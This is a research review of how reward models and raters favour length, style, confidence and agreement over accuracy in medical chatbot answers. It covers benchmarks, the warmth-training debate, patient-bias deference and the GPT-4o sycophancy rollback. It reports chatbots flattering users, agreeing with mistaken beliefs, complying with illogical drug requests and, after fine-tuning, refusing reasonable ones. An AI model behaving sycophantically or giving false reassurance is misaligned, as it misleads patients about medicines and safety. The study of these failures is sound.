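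The case for giving raters a reference rests mostly on reasoning so far. A lay rater who had the NHS page on sertraline open could see that Answer B omits the page's warning about St John's wort. The parents in Han's study had a reference and still rated the summaries more favourably than the cardiologists did, but nobody had asked them to look for errors. For a reference to help, raters probably need to be able to understand it and be told to use it.

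Preference data gathered for training seldom meet all three conditions. MedArena's raters are clinicians, but they get no reference answer, and they vote on questions they chose themselves, so those who ask out of real need may not know the answer. Developers could give the raters they hire medical training, enough time and a trusted source, but they publish little about how those raters handle health questions. Votes from a chatbot's own users are the least promising. A person who asks whether St John's wort is safe with sertraline usually doesn't know, and may tap a thumbs-up within seconds of reading that the herb is natural and widely used.

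## What reward models favour besides accuracy

Reward models learn to favour some features that developers want, such as correct warnings, and others that merely tend to appear alongside good answers, such as length, lists, a confident tone and agreement with the user.

### How length can outweigh an error

Suppose raters compare many pairs of answers about recipes and cover letters. When both answers are equally correct, raters choose the longer one 65% of the time, usually because the extra text contains something useful. When the answers are equally long but one contains an error, raters choose the correct one only 60% of the time, because many miss the error. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward model therefore learns a bonus of 0.62 (ln(65/35)) for the longer answer and a penalty of 0.41 (ln(60/40)) for the error.

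If the effects of length and accuracy add, a longer answer that contains an error gains 0.62 for its length and loses 0.41 for the error, so the reward model scores it 0.21 higher than a short, correct answer. A chatbot that initially gave each answer half the time would give the wrong one 89% of the time after training with τ = 0.1.

These numbers are invented, but they show that a reward model can learn a bonus for length even if no rater chose an answer because it was long. The bonus was fair for cover letters, where the extra text helped, but it does harm when the reward model applies it to a padded answer. Length and layout are also much easier to detect than truth. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, measures them just by counting characters and paragraph breaks.

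### Style against substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models can recognise the correct answer when the wrong one has the more impressive style. It has a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,327 questions on general chat, mathematics, programming and safety, with each answer written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. For each of three models, the table gives the share of comparisons in which the model scored the correct answer higher. Guessing would achieve 50%.

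| Model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

The Skywork model had the best overall average, but it did slightly worse than guessing when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Most of the 42-point difference between its best and worst results is probably due to style, although the concise versions were summaries and may have lost some substance too. SOLAR had the opposite tendency and did best when the correct answer was plainer, so a high score in the last column doesn't show that a model ignores style.

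An example from Liu and colleagues separates the effect of an error from the effect of added text. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the reward by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence then raised the reward by 0.19, to 4.66.

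The Skywork model averaged 95.7% on the safety questions, but these mostly test whether it scores refusing a dangerous request, such as one for bomb-making instructions, above complying with it. Detecting that an answer fails to mention a drug interaction requires a different skill.

### Changing one feature at a time

Long answers also tend to contain more lists and technical terms, so an ordinary comparison can't show which feature raised the score. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to exaggerate one feature of an answer while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then had it rewrite the result without the exaggeration, so that the model had rewritten both versions in a pair. The features were length, list format, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, four reward models scored 100 pairs, and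 three people judged each pair.

The reward models' scores went against the majority of people in 39.4% of comparisons. The models scored the list version higher 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists about as much. The mismatch was larger for jargon and vagueness, where the scores went against people's choices more than half the time. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between a feature and people's choices was −0.12, compared with 0.36 for a strong reward model's choices.

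The reward models' training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Such a small imbalance may be due to something else about those answers, but a reward model can still learn to reward the jargon itself.

A reward for vagueness would be especially harmful in health advice, because a useful warning has to be specific. "Herbal remedies can affect other medicines" is true, but it doesn't tell someone taking sertraline what to avoid. However, the questions used to test whether reward models favour vague answers were about language-technology research, so the models may respond differently to vague medical answers.

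### Agreement with a mistaken user

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2. They collected 266 misconceptions, some of them from a podcast that debunks health fads. In each test, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model scored a sycophantic answer that agreed with the user against either a bare correction, which said only that the user was wrong, or an explained correction, which also gave the reasons. To make the sycophantic answers persuasive, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each misconception and used another reward model to select the best.

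The sycophantic answer scored higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the misconceptions that Claude 2 rated most believable, the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. So the 95% may be due as much to a low reward for curt answers as to a high reward for agreement. Answer A is short and plain, and would probably score higher with a sentence about how the herb and sertraline interact.

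Crowdworkers also compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

In another test, the reward model picked the best of 4,096 answers from a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, it picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. Even a perfect judge would have done so about 25% of the time, because for those misconceptions none of the candidates was truthful. So for about half of the hardest misconceptions, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic one higher.

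The reward for agreement may come partly from the preference data. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic collected. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer the crowdworkers chose. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points.

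*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study from October 2026, also found only a weak preference for agreement. In the HH-RLHF dataset, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled raters from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right, so much of the agreement was warranted.

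These results weaken the manner view, but a reward model could still learn to favour agreement in general from examples where agreement was deserved, just as it can learn to favour length. At high stakes, the setting closer to health advice, the preference for agreeable answers rose to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

### What had improved by 2026

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models. Four were recent and ranked near the top of a public leaderboard, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

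The test for length bias used school mathematics questions, each with a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 480. The older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but it scored the padded version above the incorrect answer much more often. Padding the correct answer made several newer models more likely to score it below the incorrect one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the reward for length, and seem to have overcorrected. That would be a problem in medicine if a complete answer scored lower because its warnings made it longer.

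All five models favoured confident wording. When the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The models also tended to reward a wrong answer more when it was stated flatly than when it was hedged. Good medical advice often must express uncertainty, for example when heartburn is probably benign but the patient's history is unknown. However, the test questions had a single correct answer, and the added phrase didn't specify what was uncertain.

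To test whether reward models favour agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues used only questions on which a model gave the correct option the highest score, then added a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. The older model then favoured the suggested answer 63% of the time, compared with 24%, 31%, 43% and 58% for the newer ones. A person who writes "I've read that St John's wort is fine with sertraline" is making the same kind of suggestion.

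Newer reward models have mostly stopped favouring longer answers, and some are much less likely to favour answers that agree with a mistaken user, but they still penalise answers that express doubt. All five models are small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the private reward models behind leading chatbots may do better.

### Reward models on medical answers

Most of this evidence comes from general questions. *Med-RewardBench* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,026 questions about medical images, each with two machine-written answers. Three general practitioners chose the better answer on six dimensions: accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality.

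The researchers tested 32 models, mostly general models prompted to compare answers rather than reward models trained to output a score. The best, OpenAI's o1, agreed with the doctors 68.9% of the time. Models specialised for medicine agreed only 51% to 58% of the time, so medical training alone doesn't make a model a good judge. The researchers measured agreement between doctors on only 84 cases, so it's hard to tell how much better than 68.9% a judge could do. None of the six dimensions is safety. Newer models have since replaced those in the test.

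*ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on text-only medical answers. Licensed physicians judged the answers against written criteria for proficiency (accuracy and completeness), excellence (qualities such as empathy and coherence) and safety (severe errors such as harmful advice). The table shows how often each reward model picked the same answer as the physicians.

| Reward model | Proficiency | Excellence | Safety |
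|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PairRM-LLaMA3-8B (general) | 79.4% | 81.7% | 60.4% |
| medical_o1_verifier_3B (medical) | 77.2% | 73.3% | 53.0% |
| ProMedical-RM-8B (trained on the criteria) | 90.3% | 92.1% | 87.4% |

The general reward model did best on excellence and much worse on safety, as expected under the manner view. Even allowing for the small sample of 230 safety pairs, the model's true accuracy on such pairs is unlikely to be above about 67%. The medical model's result on safety is indistinguishable from guessing.

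Geng and colleagues suggest that the general model confuses safety with fluency. But they did not vary fluency separately, and the safety pairs may be harder. GPT-5, which they prompted as a judge, matched the physicians on 92.1% of the proficiency pairs but only 77.4% of the safety pairs.

### A test for false reassurance

Neither medical benchmark isolates false reassurance. The answers come from several models, so two answers in a pair can differ in length, tone and content at once. Separating these influences would require two sets of pairs.

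In the fact pairs, both answers would have the same length and tone but differ on one fact that would be dangerous to get wrong. For example, two equally warm answers might disagree about whether St John's wort interacts with sertraline. To test for harm by omission, the researchers would replace the warning in one answer with a harmless sentence of the same length, perhaps about the plant's history. In the tone pairs, both answers would state the same facts, including the warning, but one would be plain and the other warm.

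Let F be the average reward gap in favour of the safe answer in the fact pairs, and T the average gap in favour of the warm answer in the tone pairs. If the effects of fact and tone add up, then

reward of warm, dangerous answer − reward of plain, safe answer = T − F.

A warm but dangerous answer gets the higher reward whenever its tone adds more reward than its factual error removes. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the factual error lowered the reward by 0.01 and the extra clause raised it by 0.19, so the wrong answer scored clearly higher.

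Averages could hide the worst cases, so researchers should also report the share of fact pairs in which the safe answer scores higher. With 400 pairs, they could estimate that share to within about five percentage points. They should also compare the scores of some warm, dangerous answers with those of plain, safe ones, because the effects of warmth and safety may not simply add.

The test would also need cases where reassurance is warranted and the worse answer is a false alarm, such as mild nausea in the first week on sertraline. Without such cases, a reward model that gave extra points for any warning would pass. *BiasReducer* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its instructions for auditing answers, which count agreement, confidence or length as a fault only when it doesn't serve the user. For health advice, physicians would have to decide which reassurance is justified and check that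 the rewriting had changed no other medical fact.

### Repairs and their side effects

The simplest way to correct a reward model's bias towards long answers is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Bias Substitution* while training a small chatbot against a reward model. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the chatbot was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused both shifts. The researchers point out that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score as a lack of confidence. In health advice, it could also discourage warnings, which add length too.

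Fein and colleagues tried a more targeted method. They compared a reward model's internal activity on padded and concise answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed that component before the model computed its reward. This slightly raised the average accuracy of five reward models at picking the best of 64 answers to mathematics questions, from 62.1% to 62.8%, but lowered their average accuracy on a general benchmark from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced the penalty for expressing doubt. It failed for agreement with the user, because it reduced the reward for agreeing with users who were right as well as with users who were wrong.

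Developers can also add training pairs that teach a reward model to ignore a feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote rejected answers to exaggerate a fault such as vagueness, and kept the original winners as the preferred answers. After further training on these pairs, the reward models disagreed with people 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. For siding with the user, disagreement rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the models had already rewarded this less than people did and the new pairs widened that gap. The same method could produce pairs in which the rejected answer lacks a vital warning, but these experiments covered only the manner of answers, not medical facts.

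Training on expert judgement appears to have the largest effect in medicine. The reward model that Geng and colleagues trained on their criteria matched physicians on 87.4% of safety pairs, 27 points more than the general model. Part of that lead probably exists because the training data and the test came from the same process. Physicians also shaped the training labels only indirectly. They corrected samples of the criteria that a language model had drafted, and GPT-4.1 then applied the criteria to the answers.

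The benefit appears smaller on UltraMedical, an existing medical dataset. A reward model trained on the original labels reached 80.5% accuracy. Relabelling the data with the new criteria raised this to 81.9%, and training on each criterion separately raised it to 83.6%. Relabelling with Gunjal and colleagues' rubric method lowered accuracy to 79.0%, so written criteria do not guarantee better labels.

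A repaired reward model can look better on a fixed set of answers while causing new problems in training. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on such a set can always distinguish whether a repair has removed a bias or moved it to another feature, even if the score is based on perfect knowledge of answer quality. They reviewed 30 published repairs, including the method of Fein and colleagues, and found that none came with enough evidence to tell which had happened. They recommend using the repaired model to select answers or train a chatbot, then measuring the length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. For health advice, developers would also need to check whether those answers still contain the necessary warnings.

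## Whether training for warmth makes medical answers less accurate

Raters and reward models both tend to give higher scores to answers with a pleasant manner, so training on those scores may make a chatbot warmer. Researchers disagree about whether warmth also makes its medical answers less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, concluded that it does, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. In October 2026, Shi and colleagues replied that warmth was not the root cause.

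### Five models trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each of the chatbot's replies in the voice of the person's "closest and most supportive friend", keeping every fact but adding reassurance and validating the person's feelings. They then fine-tuned five models, training them further to imitate the rewritten replies. The models ranged from Llama-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, to GPT-4o.

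The medical test used 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions. The researchers reworded them as messages from a relative, so that "A 15-year-old boy" became "My brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o marked the answers. The warm models' error rate on these questions was 8.6 percentage points higher than the original models'.

Warmth training increased the rate of wrong answers by an average of 7.43 percentage points across four tests, which covered medical questions, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. In the researchers' statistical model, it multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by about 1.5. The average increase is below the 10 to 30 points reported in the paper's abstract.

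The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 when the user expressed admiration or deference towards the model. When the user stated a wrong belief, warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. A person who takes sertraline could easily say in one message that they feel low and have read that St John's wort is safe. But the figures combine the four tests, so they don't show how much sadness or a wrong belief affected the medical answers.

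### The cold-tone control

Fine-tuning can make a model worse whatever the tone of its training data, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on school mathematics and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm answers were shorter, and shorter answers contained more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

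The most important check was to train models to be cold rather than warm. The researchers rewrote the same replies in a concise, direct and emotionally neutral style, and fine-tuned Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 points lower than the original models'. The cold models had lower error rates than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

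According to the 2025 preprint, the researchers made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes from the warm rewriting would probably also be in the cold data, so they are unlikely to have caused the warm models' errors.

The control was weaker for GPT-4o than for the other two models, which had identical settings for both tones. Cold training of GPT-4o was unstable at the learning rate used for warm training, so the researchers lowered the rate, which makes each training step smaller. The cold GPT-4o may have stayed accurate partly because of these smaller steps.

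### The reply from Shi and colleagues

Shi and colleagues argue that a model trained for warmth should be compared with one trained on the same conversations in their original tone. They rebuilt the dataset with 15,870 conversations, about ten times as many as before, and prepared three versions. The neutral version kept the original replies, the warm version used the warmth instructions from Ibrahim and colleagues, and the adaptive version matched the tone to the subject. They trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on each version.

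The table shows the share of medical questions that each model answered correctly. MedQA was multiple-choice here. Medical-o1 is a set of medical reasoning questions with free-text answers, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer.

| Model and test | Before training | Neutral data | Warm data | Adaptive data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
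| Qwen3-8B, MedQA | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), MedQA | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Medical-o1 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3-8B, Medical-o1 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B), Medical-o1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

Training on neutral data lowered all six scores, and the scores after training on warm data were never more than 0.02 below those. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to distribution shift, because the training data were long conversations and most of the tests were single questions.

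Llama's MedQA scores are weak evidence either way. The fall from 0.59 to 0.57 is about ten questions out of 500, and the further fall to 0.56 is about five, so both could easily be chance. DeepSeek's drop of 0.10 is much clearer, and it was about as large with neutral data as with warm data. Across the three models combined, warm rewriting could plausibly have lowered MedQA scores by up to about four points more than neutral training did.

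### Warmth without training

A developer can also make a model warmer by instructing it to be warm. This involves no training, so distribution shift in the training data can't explain any loss of accuracy. Shi and colleagues tried this with the same warmth instructions, and some of their results support Ibrahim and colleagues.

Llama scored 0.550 on MedQA with a plain instruction to be accurate and concise, and 0.426 with the warmth instructions. Its Medical-o1 score halved, from 0.434 to 0.217, or from about 304 correct answers out of 700 to 152. In a separate series of shorter prompts, Medical-o1 scores also fell as the prompts asked for more empathy, from 0.439 for light empathy to 0.396 for moderate and 0.337 for extreme.

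GPT-4o-mini was much less affected. Its MedQA score fell from 0.756 to 0.732, while its Medical-o1 score rose slightly. The long warmth prompt also raised Llama's score on school mathematics from 0.390 to 0.646, so it changed more than the model's tone. Even so, the Llama results show that instructions to be warm can sharply reduce a small model's medical accuracy.

### Whether the cold control answers the reply

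Fine-tuning changes accuracy through both the data and the tone. If the two effects simply add up, then

change after neutral training = effect of data,

change after warm training = effect of data + effect of warm tone,

change after cold training = effect of data + effect of cold tone.

Shi and colleagues can isolate the effect of a warm tone by subtracting their neutral result from their warm one. Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a neutral version, so subtracting their cold result from their warm one gives the difference between the effects of the two tones.

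The cold control is still evidence against much of the reply, which doesn't discuss it. If the conversations themselves had caused most of the accuracy loss, the cold models should have become less accurate too, and they mostly didn't. The remaining possibility is that the cold models' concise style helped on factual questions and hid the loss. If the data lowered accuracy by five points and the cold style raised it by five, for example, the cold model would look unharmed, and warmth would explain only 2.4 of the 7.43 points. Llama-70B became slightly more accurate after cold training, so such a benefit is plausible.

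Both groups may also be right about the models they tested. The cold control covered only larger models, while Shi and colleagues trained only small ones. Llama-8B, the only model in both studies, was also the only one to lose general knowledge in the first study. Shi and colleagues trained their small models on about ten times as many conversations as the first study and at twice the learning rate, though they made one pass through the data instead of two. Heavier training of smaller models would probably do more general damage, so warmth would explain less of the drop in accuracy.

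The format of the test may also matter. Warmth has little room to affect a one-letter answer, and Ibrahim and colleagues' own warm models did well on multiple-choice MMLU. However, warm rewriting also made little difference on Medical-o1, which required free-text answers. Training the larger models on the unchanged replies, then asking them open-ended medical questions, would help settle the dispute.

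Neither comparison used a reward, but Shi and colleagues also ran a small experiment that did. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward for answers that an LLM judge scored as empathetic and a smaller reward for general quality. The model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its medical accuracy hardly changed, going from 0.61 to 0.63 on MedQA and from 0.36 to 0.35 on Medical-o1. Scores on trivia and on honesty under pressure each fell by about 0.06. This was a single training run, but it is the closest of these experiments to training a chatbot against a judge that scores warm answers higher.

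All these medical tests check whether the model reaches the right answer to an exam question, not whether its advice is complete.

### Adaptive tone

If uniform warmth is the problem, developers could train a model to be warm only when warmth suits the question. In Shi and colleagues' adaptive data, the tone was direct for facts, mathematics and code, firm for correcting users' mistakes, professional for medical, legal and safety questions, and warm for emotional support.

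The results for medicine are mixed. Llama got its best MedQA score, 0.61, after training on adaptive data, but Qwen3 and DeepSeek did no better with adaptive data than with warm data. Shi and colleagues then built a smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, including 1,000 medical questions. The warm versions of the three models trained on this dataset scored 0.59, 0.68 and 0.66 on MedQA, compared with 0.55, 0.64 and 0.64 for the adaptive versions. So warm training did little or no harm to MedQA scores when the training questions resembled the test, although without a neutral version for comparison, it's unclear how much the added medical questions helped.

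Models scored higher on an honesty test after adaptive-tone training than after warm training. The test checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. Warm training on the smaller dataset lowered all three models' scores by 0.09 to 0.23. Adaptive training raised Qwen3's score by 0.20 and lowered the other two models' scores by less than warm training did.

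Real messages often need more than one tone, but Shi and colleagues assigned a single tone to each source dataset in the smaller collection. As a result, every medical question there received an answer in a professional tone.

Their tests of emotional messages also show that accuracy can fall for reasons other than flattery. When they added a sad, angry, happy or desperate remark to medical reasoning questions, the original Llama's accuracy fell from 0.43 to 0.29. It sometimes referred the person to crisis support without answering the question. The two versions trained on the smaller dataset, one warm and one adaptive, each lost only about 0.04. That doesn't fit well with Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that warm models are especially vulnerable to sadness, but the test used only 100 medical questions, and both versions had been trained on similar ones.

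### Patients who have already chosen a diagnosis

A chatbot can give way to a user even without special warmth training. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play patients in 1,273 MedQA cases. In one condition, the patient described the case fully and neutrally. In the other, the patient favoured a wrong answer, emphasised the facts that fitted it and played down the rest. After three rounds of conversation, the chatbot chose one of four options.

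| Model | Neutral patient | Patient who prefers a wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| o1-mini | 87.2% | 85.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing, while o1-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, was barely affected. All these models are old, and o1-mini's results suggest that current reasoning models may resist this kind of pressure much better.

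When the chatbots were wrong, they chose the patient's preferred answer 46.7% to 81.0% of the time, depending on the model. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one third expected from random errors. That baseline is too low, because they made the most plausible wrong answer the patient's preference, and a model might choose that answer anyway. The 46.7% figure is therefore weak evidence of deference, though 81.0% is hard to explain without it. Some of the lost accuracy may also come from the patient's slanted account, which could mislead a doctor too.

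Simple instructions helped only a little. Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points, but telling them to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions lowered accuracy in four of six models.

Having o1-mini read the finished conversation and make the diagnosis helped much more, raising accuracy from 25.0% to 63.7% in GPT-3.5-Turbo's consultations. But o1-mini scored 85.1% when it talked to the biased patient itself, and at most 75.5% when it read another model's conversation with that patient. A strong model may do worse when it has to rely on a weaker model's questions and replies.

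The simulated patients never gave up their wrong belief, which made the test harsher than many real conversations. Later tests apply other kinds of pressure. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) varies the strength of the patient's belief, and *MedPRESS* (2026) applies pressure over several turns.

### Requests that the model knows are illogical

Chatbots can also give false information about facts they can otherwise get right. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested models with requests such as explaining why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand name for the same drug. The models could match nearly all the brand and generic names correctly, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each complied with all 50 illogical requests. Llama3-8B complied with 47, and even the most resistant model, Llama3-70B, rejected fewer than half.

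When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and should first recall the facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. So these models had the knowledge to answer properly but needed those instructions to use it. A person who doesn't know that the two names refer to the same drug would be unlikely to include them.

Fine-tuning on 300 examples of good refusals also worked. GPT-4o-mini then rejected all 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs, which were not in its training data, up from 12 before fine-tuning. However, it complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and the fine-tuned Llama3-8B complied with only 12. Refusing too often could stop people from getting help with ordinary questions.

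Chen and colleagues attribute the compliance to training for helpfulness. They did not compare the models with versions that lacked this training, so the experiment supports their explanation but does not establish it.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 28, 2025, OpenAI began a full rollback of an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI had finished releasing it only three days earlier. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

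The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This can happen even if the main signal itself stays the same. In an invented example, the main reward puts Answer A one point above Answer B, while users' ratings put Answer B two points above Answer A. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, Answer A scores 0.4 points higher overall. If the weights become 0.6 and 0.4, Answer B scores 0.2 points higher.

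OpenAI relied partly on the same kind of preference when it checked the update before release. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the company's standard evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the positive user feedback.

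This is the most direct evidence that user ratings can help make a widely used chatbot more flattering. But OpenAI had changed several things at once, called its explanation an early assessment, and did not report whether medical accuracy changed.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people later regret. It may do less to prevent missing drug warnings, because a person who falls ill weeks later may never connect the illness with the chatbot's advice.

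## How closely LLM judges agree with physicians

An LLM judge could check thousands of medical answers before each chatbot update, far more than the few expert testers of the GPT-4o update could have read. These checks are useful only if the judge reaches the same verdicts as physicians. The best judges now agree with physicians about as often as physicians agree with one another, which is the main evidence for the view that LLM judges are good enough. But most answers are safe, so a judge can agree with physicians nearly all the time and still miss many of the dangerous ones.

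### HealthBench's grader

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as HealthBench's grader by comparing its marks with physicians' on the same answers and criteria. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, the data contain 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, usually two for each answer-criterion pair. GPT-4.1's macro-F1 was 0.709.

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "met" and one for "not met". *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark that uses the same measure, explains that both scores count equally, however common each verdict is. A judge that always answered "met" would therefore have a macro-F1 of only 0.44, even though 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met". A judge that guessed at random, answering "met" 77% of the time, would score about 0.50. GPT-4.1 scores well above that, though far below a perfect 1.

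LLM judges agree with physicians nearly as much as physicians agree with one another. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, give HealthBench ranges of 0.57 to 0.71 for agreement between model and physician, and 0.57 to 0.73 for agreement between physicians. A smaller check in *JHealthBench-L* (November 2026), a paper on a Japanese version of HealthBench, found a larger gap. On 52 of the original English cases, graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 for agreement with the physicians, who scored 0.728 for agreement with one another.

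The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of HealthBench cases overall, 25.8% of those about emergency referrals and 30.0% of those about asking for missing context. Differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so a few unusually strict physicians can't explain the disagreement. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when the question lacked context or was ambiguous, whereas genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test questions might raise agreement a little, but missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

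The validation also covers just 34 criteria, which recur across many conversations, and leaves out the tens of thousands that physicians wrote for single conversations, such as whether an answer names serotonin syndrome. Those specific criteria may well be easier to grade, but the 0.709 figure can't show whether they are.

### Exam answers, diagnoses and specialist advice

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match between a judge and a large panel of physicians. Its benchmark, MedQADE, contains 3,800 questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Five models answered every question. Physicians marked the answers correct or incorrect, and nine models, acting as judges, then did the same.

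The comparison between judges and physicians used a core of 200 questions that all ten physicians rated. On average, a physician's ratings had a kappa of 0.709 with the majority view of the other nine. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the majority view of all ten, and the difference was well within the margin of error. The weakest, a small model called Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.327, so the result applies only to strong judges.

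These were short answers to exam questions, and the physicians could see a reference answer. Deciding whether advice to a patient omits a vital warning is probably harder. Philipp and colleagues say that their results do not establish clinical safety.

The jury study by Rouillard and colleagues is more relevant to safety. Its three models scored diagnoses more harshly than the first panel of specialists. They matched the first panel's score exactly 20% to 32% of the time, compared with 30% to 37% for the second panels, but they ranked the diagnoses in an order closer to the first panel's than the second panels did. After calibration, the jury matched or outperformed the second panels on every measure.

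An evaluator makes a severe-risk error when it rates a diagnosis as much safer than the first panel did. The jury made this error on 4.2% of the dangerous diagnoses, and the second panels made it on 16.7%. This gap is better evidence for the good-enough view than any overall agreement rate. But the second panels scored only 30 diagnoses, so their 16.7% can represent at most five errors. The jury's rate also comes from its scores before calibration, and a harsh judge rarely calls a dangerous diagnosis safe. Calibration raises those scores, which could lead to more severe-risk errors.

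A third study, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), used 40 questions that doctors had sent to specialists through Stanford's electronic consultation (eConsult) service. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions, and three physicians decided whether each of its answers agreed with the specialist's. By majority vote, 20 did and 20 did not. The best LLM judge, DeepSeek R1, matched the vote on 35 of the 40 (a kappa of 0.75). With so few cases, the true kappa could be anywhere from 0.47 to 0.90.

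The researchers compare this with the physicians' agreement with the vote, which was 0.69 to 0.90, but each physician's opinion was part of that vote, which inflates their figures. In a fairer comparison between individuals, DeepSeek R1's kappa with the three physicians was 0.55 to 0.65, while the physicians' kappas with one another were 0.34 to 0.59. On this evidence, the judge was at least as good a second opinion as another physician.

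In both the jury study and the eConsult study, though, the judge had an expert's answer to compare with. Developers seldom have one for a patient's new question.

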